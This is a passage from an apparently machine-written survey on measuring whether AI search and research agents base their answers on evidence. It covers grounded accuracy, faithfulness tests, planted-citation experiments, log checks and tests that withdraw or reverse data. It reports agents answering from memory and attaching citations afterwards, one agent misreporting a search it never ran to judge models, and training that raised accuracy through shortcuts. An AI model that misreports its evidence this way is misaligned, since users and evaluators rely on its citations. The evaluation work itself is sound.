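| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.1% | 34.2% | 10.3% | 43.1% |

About 46% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were both right and grounded: 61.6% were right, and 25.0% of those were ungrounded, which gives 61.6% × (1 − 0.250). Subtracting 25.0% from 61.6% gives 36.6%, which is too low because the 25.0% is a share of the right answers, not of all answers.

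Gemini had the lowest ungrounded-correct rate of the 20 models tested, partly, it seems, because it declined to answer so often. Every question had an answer, so those refusals count against its grounded accuracy. Qwen3-4B gave more right answers than Qwen3.5-9B but had lower grounded accuracy. Tao and colleagues attribute the reversal to Qwen3-4B's greater tendency to answer without support. People agreed with 86.5% of the judge's decisions about whether answers were right, but that check didn't cover its decisions about support.

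The choice of denominator can even change whether an intervention seems to work. *EVIDENT* tried telling Gemini not to use its internal knowledge. Grounded success fell in both languages, and the paper concludes that prompting alone isn't enough to improve grounding. The counts below follow from its published rates:

| | Tasks completed | Grounded | Completed but not grounded | Grounded, of completed |
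|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 183 | 107 | 76 | 58% |
| Told not to use internal knowledge | 139 | 96 | 43 | 69% |

The instruction removed 11 grounded answers and 33 ungrounded ones. That tradeoff is bad if a person checks every answer anyway, but it could be good if nobody does.

Training can raise accuracy and reduce lucky guesses. *DataTrace* trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that included evidence recall on right answers. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and lucky guesses fell from 16.3% to 5.4% of right answers. Training the model to imitate recorded solutions instead made both figures worse.

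### Sound answers that fail the test

A joint score gives no credit for a right answer if its evidence fails the evidence test, so a mistake in that test affects the result more than it would if evidence were scored separately. An agent can lose all credit for a right answer because it used good evidence that nobody had listed as acceptable, or because part of its answer rests on common knowledge.

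Benchmarks have tried different remedies for unlisted evidence. *FEVEROUS* leaves precision out of its score because its annotations are unlikely to be exhaustive. A system therefore isn't penalized for submitting a good extra sentence, but it still loses credit for submitting a good alternative in place of the listed evidence, as when an agent answers the Alder permit question from the five-year table. *KILT* looked for alternatives directly. For questions from one dataset, it showed annotators passages from several search systems and added a page if at least two of three annotators thought it was enough to answer the question. The average number of accepted pages per question rose from 1 to 1.57. But agreement between annotators was low, with a kappa of 0.3, so some of the new pages may not be enough and some good ones are probably still missing.

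*DataTrace* accepts only one evidence path per case. The paper reports that in 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route from the symptom to the fault could fall below the threshold. A sound investigation could then be scored as a lucky guess.

*EVIDENT* handles this better than most because its checks specify which facts the agent must find, not which pages it must find them on. For a question about a phone protection plan, the checks cover the plan's name, price, accident cover and warranty, and the agent can cite any page that shows them. *EVIDENT* still acknowledges that some tasks may have valid evidence that its checks don't allow for.

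Its reply to the objection about common knowledge is that grounding measures something other than correctness. An answer that is right but unverified still counts as a task success and loses credit only in the other two rates. The tasks ask about things like prices, availability and what a product looks like, and a model can't confirm from memory that these details are current when the request is made. This reply is convincing for the required evidence. Google's certificate may suit beginners, but a user who asked an agent to look on Coursera would expect the agent to check there.

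The reply is less convincing for claims that go beyond the evidence. The judge must reject a reason unless the page states it explicitly, and it cannot count common sense or inferred suitability as support. Suppose the IKEA page lists a sofa bed as 140 cm wide, and the agent says the sofa bed would suit a small room. Most readers would accept that inference, and Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support allows some reasoning over the evidence. But the claim could fail under EVIDENT's instructions, even though the task asks the agent to work out what would suit the user. The paper acknowledges that its criterion may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with reasonable inference.

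Some of Gemini's 21.8% may therefore be ordinary inferences rather than inventions. The rate was highest on tasks that need inference about the user (31%) and on visual tasks (29%), but that fits either explanation, since those tasks also give an agent more room to invent details. The judge's high agreement with people doesn't show which explanation is right, because the people applied the same strict criteria.

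A judge's strictness can also affect the task success rate, which is not supposed to depend on evidence. In the Oklahoma City case described earlier, the two stricter judges marked the whole task as failed.

A small review could show how much the strict standard matters. Reviewers could reread the 48 Gemini runs classed as making claims beyond the evidence and judge whether a reasonable reader would draw the same conclusions from what was on the screen. EVIDENT includes a review of this size for the runs that lacked required evidence, but not for these.

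## Testing whether the answer depended on the evidence

An agent that recalls Alder's total of 650 permits from training and then cites pages 12 and 9 passes the tests of match and support, so it also passes when the two are scored jointly. A tester can check whether the agent needed those pages by reading the record of what it did, or by changing the evidence and running the agent again.

### Removing the evidence, or removing everything else

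Tests that change the evidence are older than search agents. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that justify the right label. They separate a plausible justification, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. Write $x$ for the full text, $r$ for the part offered as justification, and $m(\cdot)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction $j$. The two tests of faithfulness are:

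$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

The first removes the justification, and a large drop suggests that the model relied on it. The second keeps only the justification, and a drop near zero means that it was enough. Here is how three agents that cite pages 12 and 9 for Alder's 650 permits might do, with invented probabilities:

| Agent | All files | Without the cited pages | Only the cited pages | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
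|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read both pages | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Recalled 650 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Read both pages, but the five-year table is also in the files | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

All three agents do well on the sufficiency test, including the one that needed no evidence. The removal test flags that agent, but it also flags the third, which finds the figures elsewhere on the second run. To rule out that an answer came from memory, a tester therefore has to remove every copy of the fact.

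ERASER's results show that one ranking of words can match people's markings better than another but be worse at identifying the words the model relied on. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, one ranking used the model's attention weights and the other used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The attention ranking agreed far better with people's markings (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect). But removing its top words left the model's confidence essentially unchanged, while removing the gradient ranking's top words lowered it by 0.046. These small models are long out of date, and this one was not very accurate, so the result shows only that matching and reliance can differ.

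DeYoung and colleagues also removed words at random, because removing any text can lower a model's confidence. On short sentence pairs, random removal lowered confidence by 0.081, and removing the words with the most attention lowered it by 0.105. Without the random comparison, the 0.105 drop would look like much stronger evidence that the model relied on those words than it is.

### Citations attached afterwards

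A model post-rationalizes when it answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite. To detect this, Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or use another source, which could be its own memory. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citation should not change as long as the answer stays the same.

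Their experiment tests the second condition. Command R+, a model trained to cite, answered real search queries using five retrieved passages. The researchers took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage, and ran the model again.

| Where they planted the phrase | How often the model cited that passage for it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
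| A passage the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were added after it had settled on an answer.

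*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still there.

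This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets answered from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set answered from other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, but pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight.

The control mattered most for passages that the researchers chose because the model had already cited them for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, but those citations could have been for the original sentence. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted claim, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also counted citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% may not be inflated by citations for other sentences.

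Both experiments measure what the citation depends on, but the answer may depend on something else. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right article both times and then chosen a citation by matching words. The citation would still mislead a reader about the source, but the model wouldn't be answering from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also raise the more charitable possibility that the model is just obeying an instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted passage does contain the claim's words. They haven't checked by hand how often that explanation fits.

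They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points. The agents had to work from five fixed passages, though, so the result may not hold when they run their own searches.

### Reading the trajectory

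A log of the run can show whether the agent opened what it cites. *EVIDENT*, for example, checks that the required evidence appeared on the agent's screen. Hirsch and colleagues go further and compare each sentence with the material the agent received.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with a program. For each question, a machine-readable contract lists which files the agent must check, which it may use and what date limit applies. The program compares this contract with the log of the agent's searches, opened files and citations. This can catch errors that a support test would miss. For example, if the question is what an employee could have known on March 5, a report from March 12 is invalid evidence even if everything in it is true.

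In Flynt's best-known case, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to determine whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie in a company's internal wiki on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that there was none. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, received only the question and the agent's written response, and gave it 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date. Flynt's program gave the answer 0 and the trajectory 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191.

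This is a good demonstration that a judge can't verify a search from the agent's own description of it. But the answer was wrong, so checking it against an ordinary answer key would have caught the failure too. The agent also answered wrongly in Flynt's other two worked examples, and the paper doesn't report how many right answers had an invalid trajectory, which is the failure it sets out to find. The test covered one model and 96 questions about a simulated company. On two of the three types of question, the model scored higher without access to the files than with it (0.487 against 0.359 on questions about whether something had happened), so its right answers are a weak basis for conclusions about evidence.

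A log also can't show whether the agent used a file after opening it, so a log check passes the agent that recalled 650 and then opened pages 12 and 9. The check can also fail an agent that did rely on evidence. An agent may get a fact from text in its prompt, and Flynt notes that such evidence never appears in the log.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines agents' reasoning between searches. Experts labelled 190 trajectories, and a judge model applied the same labels to 28,493 more. Each set of search results gets one point if it is clear and another if it is sufficient to answer the query. A reasoning step counts as grounded only if the results support every factual claim in it.

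Most agents grounded only 7% to 9% of their steps when the search results were neither clear nor sufficient. When the results were both clear and sufficient, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, grounded 64% of its steps. Search-R1 grounded only 14%, although its answers ranked second among the six agents tested. This is partly because the rules count a step as ungrounded if it contains only a plan, such as what to search for next. Search-R1 grounded 63% of the steps that summarised what it had found.

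The agents trained by reinforcement learning answered correctly 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence and 8.4% when they had none. Good evidence is probably easier to find for easy questions, so the gap doesn't show that the evidence caused the right answers. The 8.4% probably also understates how often agents can be right without evidence, because Shao and colleagues had removed questions that agents could answer without searching and questions on which an agent got credit for a speculative answer.

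One of their cases shows how hard it is to judge an agent's reasoning. Asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5, an agent retrieved a passage saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001. It said it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched further, and answered Jack Dee, which the benchmark counted as correct. Shao and colleagues describe this reasoning as completely ungrounded. But the passage, as they quote it, doesn't mention a channel, so the agent's doubt seems reasonable.

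### Withdrawing and reversing the data

Zhang and Li give a short proof that a single run can't settle the matter. Take any trajectory and answer. Two agents could produce exactly that output on the original data and still behave differently if the data changed, one following the new data and the other repeating its old answer. A scorer that sees only the original run must give both the same score. They therefore run the same agent on several versions of each dataset. The Alder question would work like this:

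| Version | What changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The pages are in a different order | Answer 650 again |
| Withdrawn | The 2018 figure is missing | Change its answer or say that the data can't settle it |
| Reversed | The 2018 figure is 410, not 310 | Answer 750 |

Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), gives credit for a right answer only if the agent also responds to both the withdrawal and the reversal:

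$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\left[\, a(E) = c^\star \ \wedge\ \big(a(T_B E) \ne a(E) \,\vee\, \text{flag}(T_B E)\big) \ \wedge\ a(T_C E) = c' \,\right]$$

Here $a(E)$ is the agent's answer on the original data $E$, and $c^\star$ is the right answer. $T_B E$ is the withdrawn version of the data, $T_C E$ is the reversed version, and $c'$ is the answer that the reversed data support. "Flag" means that the agent said the data don't support an answer.

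The right answer to the question about endothelial cells is the gene PECAM1. The withdrawn version has no PECAM1 data, and the reversed version swaps PECAM1's measurements with those of another option, PAX7, in every cell. All 16 runs were right on the original data. On the withdrawn version, all 16 still answered PECAM1, and only three flagged the problem. On the reversed version, five runs switched to PAX7, including those three. Accuracy on this question is therefore 16/16 and EGA is 3/16.

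These are the results for all 18 questions about single-cell data, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Flagged the withdrawal | Followed the reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |

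Together, the Claude agents had an accuracy of 95% but an EGA of 41%. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the drop, because reordering the data changed their answers only about 2% of the time.

Haiku has the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, partly because it often changed its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. EGA counts such a change as a response to the withdrawal, though it could be a different guess. Every agent scores between 17% and 28% on a stricter variant that requires the agent to flag the missing evidence.

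Agents reported how well the data supported their answer by choosing one of four labels, and "partially supports" didn't count as a flag under the stricter variant. After the withdrawal, agents chose that label in 13 of the 16 runs on the PECAM1 question. Some of them had noticed that the gene was missing, so a small change in the labels could change the score.

The multiple-choice format also lowers EGA. If an agent checks the three remaining genes in the data, finds that none fits, and picks the fourth, it has used the data but earns no EGA credit unless it flags the gap. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs after a withdrawal and never on the original data. Their credit for the old answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

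Low EGA could also mean that the agents can't analyse the data well enough to notice a change. To test this, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in the ten questions that named genes. For the Claude agents, accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, roughly chance, while accuracy with the data fell only from 94% to 91%. The agents now followed 93% of reversals instead of 58%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%. They could analyse the data well enough, so what they already knew about the genes had probably been overriding it.

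The sample is only 18 questions. Of the benchmark's 193 questions, 22 could be settled by a single statistic from the supplied data, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answer. Each of the five models ran three times on every version, and Claude Sonnet 5 ran once more inside a different agent program, Biomni, but repeated runs of one question add much less information than new questions would. For Opus 5.5, the 95% confidence interval for following a reversal is 39% to 80%. The gap between accuracy and EGA is large enough to be reliable despite that uncertainty, but the ranking of the models is not reliable.

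### Making a clean edit

An edit is useful only if the tester knows the correct response to it. If someone changes Alder's 2018 figure on page 12 but leaves the old one in the five-year table, the files contradict each other and either total is defensible. Zhang and Li therefore recalculated the relevant statistic on every edited file. They also had to clean the files' metadata, because one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header.

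With text, the usual edit changes one claim and leaves the rest of the passage alone. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) requires the new value to have the same type as the old one and to lead to exactly one answer. It obtained a verified edit for 5,169 of 7,276 questions, or 71%. A score based on such edits doesn't cover the other 29%, which may differ from the questions that could be edited.

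*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) adds edits that should make no difference, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant sentence. In its example of withdrawing evidence, one passage names a museum's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace. When the second passage is removed, the agent should say that the evidence identifies the founder but not the birthplace. An agent that still names the city fails, even if the city is correct.

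The scorer also needs a new answer key for each edited version. When Zhang and Li graded the reversed runs against the original key, as a benchmark that didn't account for the edit would, the runs that followed the data nearly always scored below those that ignored it. A judge model given the original key made the same mistake, but it mostly favoured the runs that followed the data once it was told that matching the key wasn't enough.

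### Blacking out the event in a video

In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's confidence depends on the right part of a video. The model gets a video and a description, such as "another person is fixing a doorknob", and returns the interval in which it happens, here 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. An answer counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the reference interval is at least 0.5.

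The researchers keep the answer fixed at the reference interval $y^\star$ and measure the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, that the model assigns to it. They measure $\ell$ on the original video $x$, on a copy $x_E$ with the event's frames blacked out, and on copies $x_O$ with the same number of frames blacked out elsewhere. The copies $x_O$ are a placebo, which shows how much any blackout of that size lowers $\ell$.

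Write $d_E$ for the fall in $\ell$ when the event is hidden, and $d_O$ for the average fall under the placebo, called the placebo drop. The measure of dependence is the difference between them:

$$\psi = d_E - d_O$$

Suppose $\ell$ is −0.50 on the original, −0.80 with the event hidden and −0.55 with other frames hidden. Then $d_E$ is 0.30, $d_O$ is 0.05 and $\psi$ is 0.25. If hiding the event lowers $\ell$ by the same amount as hiding other frames, $\psi$ is 0, however large the drop.

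Jin and colleagues use this to study training. Their main measure, $\Gamma$, is the average change in $\psi$ from the untrained model to the trained one, on questions that both get right. To see how large $\Gamma$ can be by chance, they compared models that differed only in random seed, and ignored any value within 0.23 of zero. All the models below started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was 48.0% accurate.

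| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference intervals | +9.4 | −0.09 |
| Reward for IoU | +13.6 | 0.00 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 |
| Jin and colleagues' own method | +4.4 | +1.63 |

The first five methods made the models more accurate without making their correct answers depend more on the event. Some of the accuracy came from shortcuts. When every frame was black, the original model still gave an interval for 12% of questions, and the model that had learned to imitate reference intervals gave one for 78%.

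A model with a $\Gamma$ near zero can still depend on the video. The original model already depended on it a good deal, since hiding the event removed 69% of the accuracy it had under the placebo. Among correct answers to new questions by the model trained with a reward for IoU, only 24% stayed correct with the event hidden, compared with 88% under the placebo.

Jin and colleagues' own method trains the model to lose confidence when the event disappears. When they trained it without the placebo, the model learned to lose confidence after any edit, and its placebo drop rose to 1.65. They then added one term that compares the two drops and another that limits the placebo drop, and the placebo drop fell back to about zero.

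A $\Gamma$ of 1.63 means that the extra damage from hiding the event, compared with hiding other frames, grew about fivefold in probability per token. Nearly all of that change was in the tokens that frame the answer, including the one that determines whether the model gives an interval or declines, rather than in the times themselves. The model mainly learned to decline when the event was missing, which is useful but different from locating the event better.

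Training on a measure usually makes it less trustworthy, so the researchers also tried scrambling patches of the image, an edit they hadn't used in training. This still gave values between 1.12 and 1.79 for five of their models. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities and a video with a marked event, so it would be hard to apply to a closed commercial agent on the open web.

### Known answers and implausible edits

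An agent can know an answer and still check it. Suppose four agents answer the Alder question with the original files, with the 2018 figure removed, and with that figure changed from 310 to 410:

| Agent | Original | Figure removed | Figure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies only on the pages | 650 | Can't say | 750 |
| Relies only on memory | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Prefers the pages, but silently falls back on memory | 650 | 650 | 750 |
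| Remembers 650 and checks it | 650 | 650, and says that it couldn't confirm it | 650, and says that page 12 disagrees |

EGA credits only the first agent. The third agent used the pages when they were available, but a removal test can't distinguish it from the second. Zhang and Li also associate the third agent's pattern with eliminating options, so some of the runs in that group may have been silent fallback instead. The fourth agent is arguably the most useful, but it gets no credit because it doesn't adopt the altered figure. A scorer could fix this by accepting an explicit report of the conflict as a response to a reversal.

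That leniency would matter most when the edited evidence looks wrong. In one of Zhang and Li's reversed datasets, the gene for a pigment found in the eye's rod cells appeared to be active in cone cells instead. Claude Sonnet 5 found this, concluded that the data column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" based on its knowledge of biology. A biologist might well do the same, and would be right that the data were wrong, since the researchers had altered them.

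Distrust of this kind seems to explain only some of the failures. In most runs that kept the old answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal would look ordinary to a biologist, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, the Claude agents followed it only 67% of the time, compared with 61% overall.
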